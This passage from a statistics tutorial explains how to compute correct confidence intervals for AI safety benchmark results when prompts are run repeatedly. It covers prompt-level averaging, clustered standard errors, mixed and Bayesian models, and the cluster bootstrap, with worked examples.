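For the four invented prompts in the first section, the within-prompt variance is 0.08 × 5/4 = 0.10. The observed rates have a sample variance of 0.227, so the between-prompt variance is 0.227 − 0.10/5 = 0.207. This gives ρ = 0.207/(0.207 + 0.10), or about 0.67, though four prompts are far too few for a reliable estimate.

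*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* instead calculates ρ from the design effect, which is the variance of the per-item averages divided by the variance that independent runs would produce. Subtracting one from the design effect and dividing by K − 1 gives ρ. The paper does this separately for items with correct and incorrect answers because it studies errors of judgement. A safety evaluator should analyse all prompts together, since the differences between them are part of what ρ measures.

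When each prompt is run twice, half the share of prompts with differing verdicts estimates the within-prompt variance, because two runs of a prompt with unsafe rate p differ with probability 2p(1 − p). Suppose a pilot runs 200 prompts twice, 12% of the responses are unsafe, and the verdicts differ for 12 prompts (6%). The within-prompt variance is then 0.03, the total variance is 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.106, and ρ is about 1 − 0.03/0.106 = 0.72. Chance variation in the number of differing prompts alone gives ρ a 95% range of about 0.56 to 0.87. When ρ is this high, adding prompts narrows that range more efficiently than adding runs of the same prompts.

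The pilot should use the same temperature, judge and kind of prompt as the full test. Messing recommends that it also include several judges, because in most of Messing's applications the choice of judge mattered more than temperature or further repetition. Scoring some responses twice with the same judge will show how much of the within-prompt variance is judge noise.

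## Which unit is independent: the run, the prompt or a group of prompts

The independent unit depends on the claim an evaluator wants to make. The previous sections treated prompts as a sample from a larger population, but some claims are narrower. A company may want to know how its model handles 100 particular requests that users have complained about, in which case it already has every prompt it cares about. Other claims are so broad that even the prompts are not independent. The scores can be identical in all these cases, so the evaluator cannot identify the independent unit from the data alone.

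### When the prompts are fixed

Suppose an evaluator repeats a study whose claim concerns exactly these prompts. The repeat uses the same prompts, and only the runs are new. Each prompt's rate is now a constant, and the differences between easy and hard prompts are no longer a source of error. Runs are independent once the prompt is given, like tosses of a single coin, so the variance of the average contains only the within-prompt part:

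variance of the average with fixed prompts = within/(nK)

To estimate the variance, the evaluator calculates p̂(1 − p̂)/(K − 1) for each prompt, adds the results and divides by n². Statisticians call this a stratified estimate. For the four invented prompts of the first section, its square root, the standard error, is about 7 percentage points. The standard error for harmful requests in general was about 24 points. The textbook formula gave 11, which is wrong both for these four prompts and for harmful requests in general.

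The example of 100 prompts with 10 runs each, a 10% unsafe rate and ρ = 0.6 shows the same pattern:

| Method | Standard error | 95% interval | Claim it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs stratified by prompt | 0.60 points | 8.8% to 11.2% | These 100 prompts |
| All runs pooled | 0.95 points | 8.1% to 11.9% | Neither |
| Prompts as the sample | 2.40 points | 5.3% to 14.7% | Requests of this kind |

Pooling is too cautious for fixed prompts because it treats the runs as draws from one large mixture in which the share of hard prompts could vary from study to study, when fixing the prompts also fixes that share. The pooled interval is too wide by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ). This explains why Zhou and colleagues found it about twice as wide as necessary for their 99 programming problems, where the median correlation of ρ = 0.744 gives a factor of 1.98.

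The stratified estimate needs at least two runs per prompt, because one run gives no measure of how much the result varies. Even five runs can miss this variation when failures are rare. A prompt that fails in 2% of runs will give five safe answers about 90% of the time, and it then adds nothing to the estimated variance.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) name the two targets in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in February as AI 800-3. They call performance on the questions in a benchmark "benchmark accuracy" and performance on all potential questions similar to those "generalized accuracy". They illustrate the distinction with 22 frontier models on three benchmarks.

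The two estimates are usually close, but their intervals differ. NIST's *New Report* compares methods on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. A common method divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. This gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy, though repeated runs can narrow it somewhat. The interval is much too wide for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In that case, one model did better on these questions, but there are too few questions to show that it would do better on others.

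The models that NIST tested scored about 83% on each of two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tests. One task was word problems about small tables, and the other was judging whether formal arguments are valid. The models were more consistent across runs of the same table question, but their accuracy varied more from one table question to another, so ρ is higher for the table task. With equal numbers of questions and several runs of each, the table task would give a narrower interval for benchmark accuracy and a wider one for generalized accuracy.

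NIST leaves the choice of target to the evaluator but observes that evaluators often want to draw conclusions about a larger set of questions. A study can also treat some factors as fixed and others as sampled. Messing treats test items and instruction wording as sampled, but the model and temperature as fixed.

One objection to treating prompts as a sample is that benchmark authors write or collect them rather than drawing them at random from all harmful requests. The standard error therefore covers, at best, other requests that the same method would have produced. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The average similarity, based on shared words, was 0.18 among benchmark prompts and 0.057 between benchmark prompts and real queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so this comparison does not show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

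The objection is correct, and it means that even the wide interval leaves out some uncertainty. It justifies the narrow interval only if the evaluator limits the claim to the prompts tested. An evaluator who thinks those prompts don't represent any wider set can treat them as fixed and make that limited claim.

### The fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists who study language met this problem decades ago. In a thought experiment that Coleman proposed in 1964 and Clark took up in 1973, a researcher wants to know whether people handle nouns better than verbs, so she tests many people on a random sample of each. Even if nouns and verbs are equally easy in general, her nouns may be easier than her verbs, and with enough participants the difference will be significant. A colleague who picks other words may find a significant difference in the opposite direction. Each result applies only to the words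 tested. Clark used the term "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" for the error of treating a sample of words as if it were the whole population. Adding participants makes the wrong conclusion look stronger, just as adding runs does in a benchmark.

Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, applied the argument to GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. They asked it how often a word appears in a list, using 500 new random lists for each version of the task. With 15 items, each either "mango" or "peach", GPT-4 was right 61.2% of the time when the question came before the list and 88.6% when it came after. With 20 items, replacing the two fruits with "airedale" and "aspidistra" lowered accuracy from 48.2% to 29.6%.

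The textbook margin of error for 500 lists is at most 4.4 percentage points. This is reasonable for new lists of the same words with the same question. It is far too small for the claim that GPT-4 can count 15 items with 61% accuracy, because that claim covers other words and other phrasings of the question, and each version of the task used only one set of words and one phrasing. Ball and colleagues conclude that such margins are only lower limits on the true uncertainty.

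Newer models are also sensitive to how a question is asked. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, compares two answer formats for BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. Five frontier models gave unbiased answers to 83.0% of the questions when choosing from a list and 99.2% when answering the same questions freely. More lenient marking of free answers probably does not explain the gap, because scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 9.2 points with the same change. More runs or more questions in the same format would not have revealed the difference.

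### Counting runs to predict failures in use

Counting runs is reasonable when the question is how often a model will fail under repeated use. Broadwater counts runs in Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing (APST), a method adapted from the stress tests used on electronic components. APST treats each response as a Bernoulli trial, an event that either happens or does not, with a fixed probability. The study's 90 prompts cover 18 risk categories, and the figures below come from 100 runs of each prompt at temperature zero.

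Multiplying the failure rate by the expected number of queries gives the expected number of failures. If both harmful answers and other failures to refuse count, Google's small model Gemma 3N would fail 19,504 times in 100,000 queries and GPT-OSS 20B 1,715 times. If only harmful answers count, the figures are 5,361 and 1,262, so the gap between the models depends heavily on how failure is defined.

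The runs show how often each model fails on these 90 prompts, and they reveal failures that a shorter test misses. For all four models in the study, fewer prompts were free of failures after repeated sampling than in a test with three runs per prompt.

Many runs per prompt are also needed to predict what happens when someone keeps sending the same request. Suppose two models both fail in 10% of runs. The first fails 10% of the time on every prompt, and the second always fails on a tenth of the prompts and never on the rest. Someone who sends a randomly chosen prompt 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer from the first model and a 10% chance from the second. Running each prompt only once would not reveal this difference.

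Broadwater also writes that the method gives failure estimates that "generalize beyond individual test cases". Having only 90 prompts limits the precision of those estimates, however many times each prompt is run. If ρ, the correlation between runs of the same prompt, were 0.8 for Gemma 3N (a value chosen for illustration), the 95% interval for its failure rate on similar prompts would be about 12% to 27%. Treating the 9,000 responses as independent would give an interval of 18.7% to 20.3%.

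The formula for predicting failures in use assumes that users send the same mix of requests as the test. The figure of 19,504 is the expected number of failures in 100,000 queries that consist of these 90 prompts in equal shares, and no real service receives such a mix. Broadwater presents the formula as requiring independent responses, but it does not, because an expected total is the sum of the individual probabilities whether or not the events are independent.

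The uncertainty around the prediction does depend on whether responses are independent. Broadwater calls assuming independence a practical approximation and warns that correlated responses would make the uncertainty look too small. When comparing temperatures, Broadwater resamples prompts to get the error bars.

### Prompts that come in groups

Safety prompts can depend on each other, as Miller's questions about a shared passage do. Benchmark authors may fill one template with many topics, paraphrase a request or translate it, and a model that mishandles one version will probably mishandle others. Kaur replaces K with the number of prompts per group and calculates a design effect of 1.9 for groups of 10 with a correlation of only 0.1. With 25 prompts per group at the same correlation, the design effect is 3.4, so 1,000 such prompts provide about as much information as 290 independent ones.

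Jang, Son and colleagues (2026), in *CuRSE-Bench*, show how grouping affects results. They studied prompts for image generators that look harmless to most people but are offensive in a particular culture. They started from 1,452 documented examples, each with a symbol or practice, the region where it causes offence and its meaning there. A language model turned these into 10,709 prompts, about seven per example. Another model rated each prompt's harmfulness from 0 to 10, once with background knowledge about the region and once without. The ratings averaged 0.82 points higher with that knowledge.

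Prompts based on the same example differ only in incidental details, so Jang and colleagues grouped the prompts by the documented reason for the harm and analysed the averages of the resulting 1,410 clusters. The gap was 0.80 points (95% interval 0.74 to 0.86), so the main finding held.

Many of the detailed findings lost significance when each cluster, rather than each prompt, counted as one observation. The benchmark has 60 combinations of region and type of harm, and the gap was significant in 42 of them when counted by prompt but in only 23 when counted by cluster. The combinations that lost significance had few clusters.

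The average hardly moved because grouping mainly changes the uncertainty when the groups are of similar size. The effect on uncertainty is clearer in another result from the study, in which judges with knowledge of a prompt's region rated the prompt higher than judges with knowledge of other regions. The interval for this difference was 0.82 to 0.87 when counted by prompt and about twice as wide, 0.77 to 0.88, when counted by cluster.

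The clusters also belong to six larger regions, which are too few to represent the world's cultures, so the results apply only to those six. The results also depend on the judge. When Jang and colleagues repeated the East Asian part with eight other judge models and a simpler description of the region, the gap ranged from 0.06 to 0.82.

An evaluator can group prompts only if their origins are recorded. Jang and colleagues recorded each prompt's source example, which made their second analysis possible. If a benchmark includes neither the templates nor the sources of its prompts, later users have to guess which prompts belong together.

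### An adaptive attack counts once

Human red-teamers, who try to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses, usually try a request, read the refusal, change their approach and try again. Kaur argues that such a campaign is a single trial, even if the attacker sends a hundred requests. The fiftieth request depends on the answers to the previous 49, and the attacker's skill and strategy affect every request. An attacker with one bad idea may fail a hundred times for the same reason. A second trial requires a different person, or a different random seed for an automated attack, and must carry nothing over from the first.

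Suppose five attackers send 100 probes each and none succeeds. If all 500 probes are treated as independent trials, the upper 95% limit on the success rate is 0.6% per probe. If each attacker's 100 probes are instead treated as one campaign, the upper 95% limit on the probability that a campaign succeeds is 45%, because five campaigns are too few to rule out much. Anyone worried about determined attackers needs the limit per campaign.

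One campaign can be strong evidence if it distinguishes well between safe and unsafe models. In Kaur's example, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptably safe ones, so an unsuccessful campaign is nine times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one. If unsafe models failed on one benchmark prompt in 1,000 and safe ones on one in 2,000, a model would have to pass about 4,400 prompts without failing to provide equally strong evidence.

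If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of safe models, even five failed campaigns provide less evidence than the single one did. These rates are illustrative. To measure the first, evaluators have to run campaigns against a model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often the attacks succeed.

The same reasoning applies to automated attacks. A program that rewrites each of 100 harmful requests up to 50 times has made 100 independent trials, as long as it starts from scratch on each request. Once an attack has found a prompt that works, repeating that prompt is a good way to measure how reliably it works, because the claim is then only about that prompt.

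### Units in published evaluations

One evaluation may need several units. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 141 prompts about protein design and ran each one five times at temperature 0.7. The prompts form 47 sets of three. Each set describes one task for a harmless protein, a borderline one and one that could be misused. Another 15 prompts ask for help that any model should refuse.

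Seven models each refused those 15 prompts in all 75 runs. Weidener and colleagues report a 95% interval of 95.1% to 100%, which treats the 75 runs as independent. The same formula gives 79.6% to 100% if it counts the 15 prompts instead. Weidener and colleagues expect a well-aligned model to refuse at least 95% of such requests, and only the interval based on runs is entirely above that threshold. The results show that these models reliably refuse these 15 prompts, but 15 prompts are too few to show that they would refuse 95% of similar ones.

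In the main test, Weidener and colleagues found that the odds of a refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others. They give two intervals for this figure, and the effect is large across both. The interval that allows for correlation between answers to the same prompt, 14.6 to 30.3, suits a claim about these 19 models. A claim about Anthropic's models in general, of which the study has only four, needs the interval that allows for correlation between answers from the same model, 5.7 to 77.6. Even this interval may be too narrow, because methods of this kind tend to understate uncertainty when there are few groups.

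The unit is harder to identify for the finding that refusals increase with risk. Weidener and colleagues report a p-value of 4.6 × 10⁻⁸⁴ for the comparison between prompts with potential for misuse and harmless ones. Each group has only 47 prompts, and with 47 values per group their test cannot give a p-value below about 10⁻²⁷. The calculation must therefore have counted answers from different models, or different runs, as separate observations. The increase is probably real, but this p-value greatly overstates the evidence that new prompts would show it.

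Developers' documents often give too little information to identify the independent unit. In Kaur's review of nine public disclosures, only one result came with both the exact number of harmful responses and the exact number tested, though nine documents are a small sample of what developers publish. Messing surveyed ten benchmarks and found that two chatbot rankings, AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, report intervals that account for the choice of test items. None of the ten separated the variance due to prompt wording or temperature.

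Kaur proposes a reporting template that would solve much of this problem. For each category of harm, developers would state whether they count prompts, campaigns or complete repetitions of the test, and report the numbers of units and failures on that basis. They would also report the number of runs per prompt and either ρ or an upper limit for it. They would give an exact binomial interval and, where prompts or runs are correlated, a second interval from a model that includes the correlation. Most of these entries would take little extra work, because developers already have the data when they finish an evaluation.

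### A rule for naming the unit

The independent unit is the largest thing that someone repeating the study to test the same claim would have to replace as a whole with a new draw. The sample size is the number of these units in the study.

| Claim | What a repeat would draw afresh | Independent unit |
|---|---|---|
| This prompt makes the model fail 30% of the time | Runs of the prompt | Run |
| The model fails on 10% of runs of these 100 prompts | Runs of each prompt | Run, stratified by prompt |
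| The model fails on 10% of requests of this kind | Prompts | Prompt |
| The same, when the prompts come from templates, paraphrases or translations | Templates or original requests | Group of prompts |
| A skilled attacker can rarely break the model | Attackers and their campaigns | Campaign |
| One company's models refuse more often than other companies' models | Models | Model |

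## Averaging the runs of each prompt before testing

Most claims about a model's safety are about how it handles a certain kind of request, so the independent unit is the prompt. For such claims, an evaluator can avoid pseudo-replication by averaging each prompt's runs into one number before calculating any statistics. A benchmark of n independently drawn prompts then gives n independent values, and the ordinary statistical formulas work.

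### The procedure

1. Score every run as 1 (unsafe) or 0 (safe).
2. Average the scores of each prompt's runs to estimate that prompt's rate.
3. Average the n estimated rates to get the unsafe rate for the benchmark.
4. Calculate the sample standard deviation of the n rates: square each rate's distance from the average, add the squares, divide by n − 1 and take the square root.
5. Divide the standard deviation by √n to get the standard error.
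6. Multiply the standard error by the t-test threshold for n values, and add and subtract the result to get a 95% interval. The threshold is 3.18 for four prompts, 2.26 for ten and 1.98 for a hundred.

The table compares the results of this procedure for the four invented prompts from the first section with a pooled analysis of the same 20 scores. The last row gives the results of testing whether the true rate could be 20%.

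| | One average per prompt | All runs pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 0, 0.2, 1, 0.8 | Ten 1s and ten 0s |
| Sample size | 4 | 20 |
| Estimated unsafe rate | 50% | 50% |
| Standard error | √(0.227/4) = 23.8 points | √(0.25/20) = 11.2 points |
| Threshold | 3.18 | 1.96 |
| 95% interval | −26% to 126% | 28% to 72% |
| p-value against a rate of 20% | 0.30 | 0.007 |

The pooled analysis rejects a rate of 20% with high confidence, while the analysis by prompt finds no real evidence against it. The interval by prompt extends to impossible values, below 0% and above 100%, because the formula assumes a bell-shaped distribution and four prompts are far too few to justify that assumption. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents evalstats, a software package that reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

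The textbook standard error formula, √(p(1−p)/n), is only right for scores of exactly 0 or 1, so it is wrong for averaged scores, which can be fractions. Miller found that Meta's technical report on Llama 3 had applied it to fractional scores. This mistake tends to make confidence intervals too wide. In the earlier example of 100 prompts with 10 runs each, the formula would give a standard error of 3.0 points instead of 2.4, which would hide all the precision gained from the extra runs.

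When no run fails, every average is zero and so is the standard error, so the standard error can't be used to measure uncertainty. The evaluator can still calculate an upper limit from the number of prompts. By Kaur's calculation, no harmful answers on 520 prompts gives an upper 95% limit of 0.57%. That limit also holds if each prompt had five runs, because the average failure rate cannot exceed the share of prompts that fail at least once in five runs. Treating the 2,600 runs as independent would give a limit of about 0.12%, which is too low for a claim about new prompts.

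### Whether averaging wastes data

When every prompt has the same number of runs, averaging reduces the 20 scores to four without changing the estimate, because the average of the per-prompt averages equals the average of all the scores. The extra runs still improve precision. With only the first run of each prompt, the data would be 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the standard error would be 28.9 points instead of 23.8.

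The evaluator can compute the correct standard error without knowing ρ, because the spread of the per-prompt averages already includes the noise from the runs. The expected sample variance of these averages is between + within/K, the variance needed for that standard error.

In *HiBayES*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) object that averaging first removes the variance across repeats and makes overconfident estimates more likely. For the reason just given, this objection fails for a single benchmark average with equal K. But averaging does lose information when scores are graded, such as ratings from 0 to 10. An evaluator then can't tell from the averages alone how much of their spread comes from the prompts and how much from the runs, so estimating ρ requires the individual scores.

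Clustered standard errors use every score and give almost the same result. Treat each prompt as a cluster, and let m be the overall average. The clustered variance adds up each prompt's deviations from m, squares the n sums, adds the squares and divides by (nK)². The K deviations of prompt i add up to K(p̂ᵢ − m), where p̂ᵢ is the prompt's average, so K² cancels:

clustered variance = Σ(p̂ᵢ − m)²/n²

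variance from the averages = Σ(p̂ᵢ − m)²/(n(n − 1))

The clustered variance is (n − 1)/n times the variance computed from the prompt averages, where n is the number of prompts. For the four invented prompts, the sums of deviations are −2.5, −1.5, 2.5 and 1.5, so the clustered standard error is √(17/400), or 20.6 points, compared with 23.8 from the averages. With 100 prompts the two standard errors differ by only 0.5%, and many statistical packages apply a correction that removes the difference.

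Software does not always prevent pooling. The evalci library by Chandrahas takes a table with one row per score and an optional column numbering the repeated runs of each item. Besides the resampling function mentioned earlier, it offers the standard Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals for binary scores. These assume independent scores, so an evaluator who passes every run to them gets the pooled result. Arawjo's evalstats detects repeated runs automatically and reports both the averages and the variance for each item.

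Repeated runs are unnecessary on some multiple-choice benchmarks. If the model answers with a single token and no prior reasoning, the evaluator can often read the probability of each answer directly from the model. Miller recommends using the probability of the correct answer as the prompt's score, which is equivalent to averaging infinitely many runs. The rest of the procedure stays the same.

### Unequal numbers of runs

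Runs can go missing because a server fails or a judge returns an unreadable verdict. Suppose four of the five runs of prompt C, whose runs were all unsafe, are lost. The four per-prompt averages are still 0, 0.2, 1 and 0.8, with a mean of 50%. But the pooled average falls to 6 unsafe runs out of 16, or 37.5%, although the model has not changed.

Averaging by prompt gives each prompt equal weight and estimates the rate for a randomly drawn prompt. Pooling all the runs estimates a rate weighted towards prompts with more runs. That weighted rate is rarely meaningful unless the evaluator chose the number of runs for each prompt to match how often users send that request. The clustered formula, applied to all the scores, gives the standard error of the pooled average, so it no longer matches the standard error from the per-prompt averages when K differs between prompts.

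Luettgau and colleagues point out that prompts with fewer runs have noisier averages, which violates the usual t-test's assumption of equal variances. This matters little for a single model's average, because the sample variance of the prompt averages still estimates their mean variance correctly, and dividing it by the number of prompts gives the right variance for the overall mean.

The most precise weights are proportional to 1/(between + within/Kᵢ), where Kᵢ is the number of runs of prompt i, provided that Kᵢ is unrelated to the prompt's rate. At ρ = 0.8, a prompt with five runs should count only 1.19 times as much as a prompt with one, so equal weights lose little precision. At ρ = 0.1, it should count 3.6 times as much, so equal weights lose more.

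Weighting can also change the overall score when it combines several benchmarks. Luettgau and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which got about 47% of 1,257 coding items and 84% of 6,768 reasoning items right. Pooling all the items gives about 78%, and giving the two domains equal weight gives about 66%. Luettgau and colleagues regard the pooled figure as an overestimate, but whether it is one depends on what the score is meant to measure. It would be the right figure for a user whose requests had the same mix of coding and reasoning as the test.

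Even with equal weights, some runs may be missing because of what they contained. If a provider's filter blocks the most harmful answers before the judge sees them, the remaining runs make the model look safer than it is. An evaluator can bound the resulting error by counting the missing runs first as all safe and then as all unsafe. For example, a prompt with one unsafe answer in three valid runs and two missing runs has an unsafe rate between 20% and 60%.

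The other problem arises when the results determine how many runs a prompt gets. Suppose an evaluator repeats each prompt until it fails once and then stops. A prompt with a true failure rate of 10% will fail on the first run a tenth of the time, giving an estimate of 100%. Its estimate will average about 26%. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), which proposes a Bayesian method for evaluating language models, recommends adding samples until the intervals are narrow enough. An evaluator who does this is safer adding the same number of runs to every prompt.

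### Mean, majority vote or any failure

The mean is one of several ways to reduce a prompt's runs to a single number. An evaluator could instead record whether most of the runs failed, or whether any did. All of these methods avoid pseudo-replication, because each prompt contributes one value, but they measure different things.

Suppose a model never fails on 60 of 100 prompts, fails in 10% of runs on another 30, and fails in 90% of runs on the last 10. The table shows the average result of each summary for this example.

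| Runs per prompt | Mean of all runs | Majority of runs unsafe | Any run unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| 5 | 12.0% | 10.2% | 22.3% |
| 25 | 12.0% | 10.0% | 37.8% |

The mean estimates the share of unsafe responses and does not depend on the number of runs, K. As K grows, the majority vote approaches 10%, the share of prompts on which the model usually fails. The share of prompts with any failure rises towards 40%, the share on which the model can fail at all. An "any failure" figure therefore cannot be interpreted without K, and two models' figures are comparable only at the same K.

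Counting a prompt as failed if any of its runs fails is appropriate when an attacker can keep trying. Coding benchmarks often report the equivalent for success, pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Estimating pass@k for a large k normally takes many runs. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) instead models how success rates vary across tasks, and its estimates from five trials per task closely followed the results from 80. *Don't Pass@k* reports that, on four sets of competition mathematics problems, model rankings based on averages became stable with fewer samples than rankings based on pass@k.

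Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reports that 4 of 328 prompts were flagged, but not how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers can set limits on that number only by assuming a rule for flagging. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.22%. If Anthropic instead flagged prompts by their average score, some of the other 324 prompts may also have had harmful responses, so the total could exceed 20. Readers could have calculated every summary in the table above if Anthropic had published the number of harmful responses for each prompt.

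Arawjo objects to both averages and pass@k because they hide how much results vary between runs of the same prompt. A histogram of the per-prompt rates would show this variation.

### Regression with an effect for each prompt

A mixed-effects logistic regression keeps every run and models the differences between prompts directly. It works with log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of an unsafe answer divided by the probability of a safe one. For prompt i,

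log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)) = β + uᵢ

where β is the same for all prompts and uᵢ is prompt i's departure from it. The method assumes that the values of uᵢ follow a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and that runs are independent once the prompt is given.

This adds little for a single average, but it is useful when a study varies several things at once. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) ran prompts from two safety benchmarks, BBQ and SafetyBench, several times under different combinations of search and modality. Its regressions include an effect for each prompt and jointly estimate the effects of search, modality and their combination. Averages by prompt could answer the same questions, but each would need a separate comparison.

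The coefficient β describes a typical prompt, not the average over prompts. If the typical prompt has an unsafe rate of 2% and σ is 3, the average rate over all prompts is about 13%, because a minority of prompts with high rates raises it. An evaluator who converts β into a percentage and reports it as the benchmark's unsafe rate would understate that rate by a factor of about six. The correct figure is the average of the predicted rates over the whole bell curve.

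NIST's comparison of methods on the GPQA-Diamond science questions also included a mixed model. For claims about new questions of the same kind, its accuracy estimates were similar to those of the simpler methods, and its intervals were the narrowest. Averaging several runs per question, as in the procedure above, gave the next narrowest intervals.

NIST attributes the mixed model's extra precision to additional assumptions and claims this advantage only when the model is well specified. A mixed model allows some checks of those assumptions. It also estimates each question's difficulty, which can expose faulty items. In a safety benchmark, a prompt on which nearly every model "fails" may be a harmless request or one whose responses the judge scores incorrectly.

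A regression can also give a small p-value because it leaves out a source of variation. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares AI and human reviews of scientific papers, with several criticisms per review. Averaging by paper gave p = 0.046 for the difference in correctness between the best human reviewer and GPT-5.2, while a mixed-model regression on the individual criticisms gave p < 0.001. The paper attributes the smaller p-value to the regression's greater statistical power.

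That may be only part of the reason. The regression gives each paper its own effect but assumes that the gap in log-odds between two reviewers is the same on every paper. If GPT-5.2 does unusually badly on some papers, its errors there are correlated, but the regression treats them as independent. The averages by paper already include this variation. A safety evaluator who uses regression to compare two models should therefore let the difference between the models vary by prompt.

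### Hierarchical Bayesian models

A Bayesian model starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value is before the test, and updates it with the data to produce a posterior distribution. An interval that contains 95% of the posterior is a 95% credible interval. A hierarchical model assumes that the prompts' rates come from a shared distribution and estimates that distribution together with the rates, so results on the other prompts inform the estimate for each one.

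The beta-binomial model is a simple example. It assumes that the rates follow a beta distribution, whose two parameters, a and b, allow many shapes, including one with peaks near both 0 and 1. The average rate is a/(a + b), and ρ equals 1/(a + b + 1). A prompt with x unsafe answers in K runs gets the estimate

(a + x)/(a + b + K)

This pulls the observed rate x/K towards the average, and the pull is weaker when ρ is high. If the average rate is 12% and a prompt failed in its only run, the estimate for that prompt is 82% at ρ = 0.8, because one run provides most of the information about it. At ρ = 0.1, the estimate is 21%.

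This flexibility matters when most prompts either always fail or never do. Luettgau and colleagues analysed results on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents, with ten repeats per task and model. On most tasks, a model passed every time or failed every time. A beta-binomial model did better than a binomial one on a standard measure of how well a statistical model should predict new data. The refusal tests described earlier had the same pattern, so a beta-binomial model is probably a good choice for them too.

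Hierarchical models are most useful when the data have several levels, such as runs within prompts, prompts within harm categories and categories within benchmarks. If an evaluator wants a rate for each category and some categories have only a few prompts, averaging by prompt would give those categories very wide intervals. A hierarchical model narrows the intervals by using information from the other categories. This helps when the categories are similar, but the result can be misleading for a category that really differs from the rest.

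The Bayesian approach takes extra work because the analyst has to choose priors and check that the fitting algorithm has converged. The institute's software package, also called *HiBayES*, is intended for people who have already explored their data and candidate models.

Luettgau and colleagues argue that their approach remains reliable with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, but with so few, much of the stability comes from the prior. In their analysis of coding and reasoning, the prior for the spread between domains had a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, while the two estimates were about 1.8 apart. Thousands of answers outweighed that prior, but with only a dozen prompts in each domain, it would probably have pulled the estimates close together. An evaluator with a small benchmark should therefore repeat the analysis with a wider prior and report both results.

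## Resampling whole prompts with the bootstrap

The formulas so far give the uncertainty of an average, but some results, such as a model's place in a ranking, have no simple formula for their uncertainty. The bootstrap estimates it by resampling the existing data. It handles repeated runs correctly if the evaluator resamples whole prompts, each with all its runs.

### How the bootstrap works

Repeating a test many times with new prompts would show how much the result varies, but this is usually too expensive. The bootstrap instead treats the n collected prompts as the population and draws new sets of n prompts from them with replacement, so the same prompt can appear more than once in a set. A set of 100 draws from 100 prompts contains about 63 different ones on average. The variation in the result across these sets estimates how much it would vary between sets of newly collected prompts.

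The version for repeated runs is the cluster bootstrap, in which each prompt and its runs form one cluster:

1. Draw n prompts at random, with replacement, from the n in the benchmark.
2. Keep all the runs of each drawn prompt. A prompt drawn twice counts as two prompts.
3. Recalculate the statistic exactly as for the original data.
4. Repeat these steps several thousand times and record each result.
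5. Sort the results and cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The remaining range is a 95% percentile interval, and the standard deviation of all the results is the standard error.

The four invented prompts, with rates of 0, 0.2, 1 and 0.8, have only 256 possible redraws, so the exact answer is easy to work out. The standard deviation of the 256 averages is 20.6 points, the same as the clustered standard error in the previous section. Only five redraws average below 10% and five above 90%, so the interval runs from 10% to 90%. Unlike the t-test interval, it contains no impossible values.

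When the statistic is an average and every prompt has the same number of runs, the evaluator can also average each prompt's runs and then resample the n averages. *Scientific Agents* (Kassis, 2026) tested whether a long description of a scientist's working methods helps an AI agent. The agent attempted 60 bioinformatics problems three times with the description and three times without it. Kassis averaged the three runs for each problem and resampled the 60 results. The description lowered the share of problems solved by 10.0 percentage points, with an interval of 3.3 to 16.7. The drops in the three individual runs were 11.7, 18.3 and 0 points.

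More redraws make the simulation more precise, but they add no information about the model, because 10,000 redraws from a set of 20 prompts still use only those 20 prompts.

### Why redrawing individual runs fails

If the evaluator instead pools all 20 scores from the invented example and draws 20 with replacement, each draw independently has a 50% chance of being unsafe, because half the scores in the pool are unsafe. The standard error is therefore 11.2 points, the same as with the pooled formula.

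The error arises because this procedure draws runs of the same prompt separately. Prompt C failed in all five runs, and a new set of prompts might contain no prompt like it or several. When the computer draws whole prompts, C's five failures are included or left out together. If it draws single runs instead, nearly every redraw contains a few of them, and the averages stay too close to 50%. Miller points out that dependence between scores violates an assumption of the bootstrap, as it does for the usual formula.

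### Variants that estimate different things

An evaluator may draw prompts correctly but then keep only one randomly chosen run for each drawn prompt, instead of all K. Each score then has the full variance, between prompts plus within prompts, so the bootstrap gives the standard error of a test that runs every prompt once. That standard error is too large for the average of K runs.

Another option is to draw prompts and then draw K runs, with replacement, from the K runs of each drawn prompt. This seems more thorough because it imitates both random steps of the test. However, it counts the noise from the runs nearly twice. The observed per-prompt rates already contain that noise, so their variance is between + within/K. Redrawing the runs adds more. For a prompt with observed rate p̂, the average of K redrawn runs has variance p̂(1 − p̂)/K. The average of p̂(1 − p̂) over prompts is expected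 to be within × (K − 1)/K, for the reason given in the section on pilots. The extra variance per prompt is therefore within × (K − 1)/K², and averaging over n prompts divides it by n:

two-stage variance = (between + within/K + within × (K − 1)/K²)/n

The noise from the runs counts 2 − 1/K times, which is 1.5 times with two runs per prompt and 1.9 times with ten.

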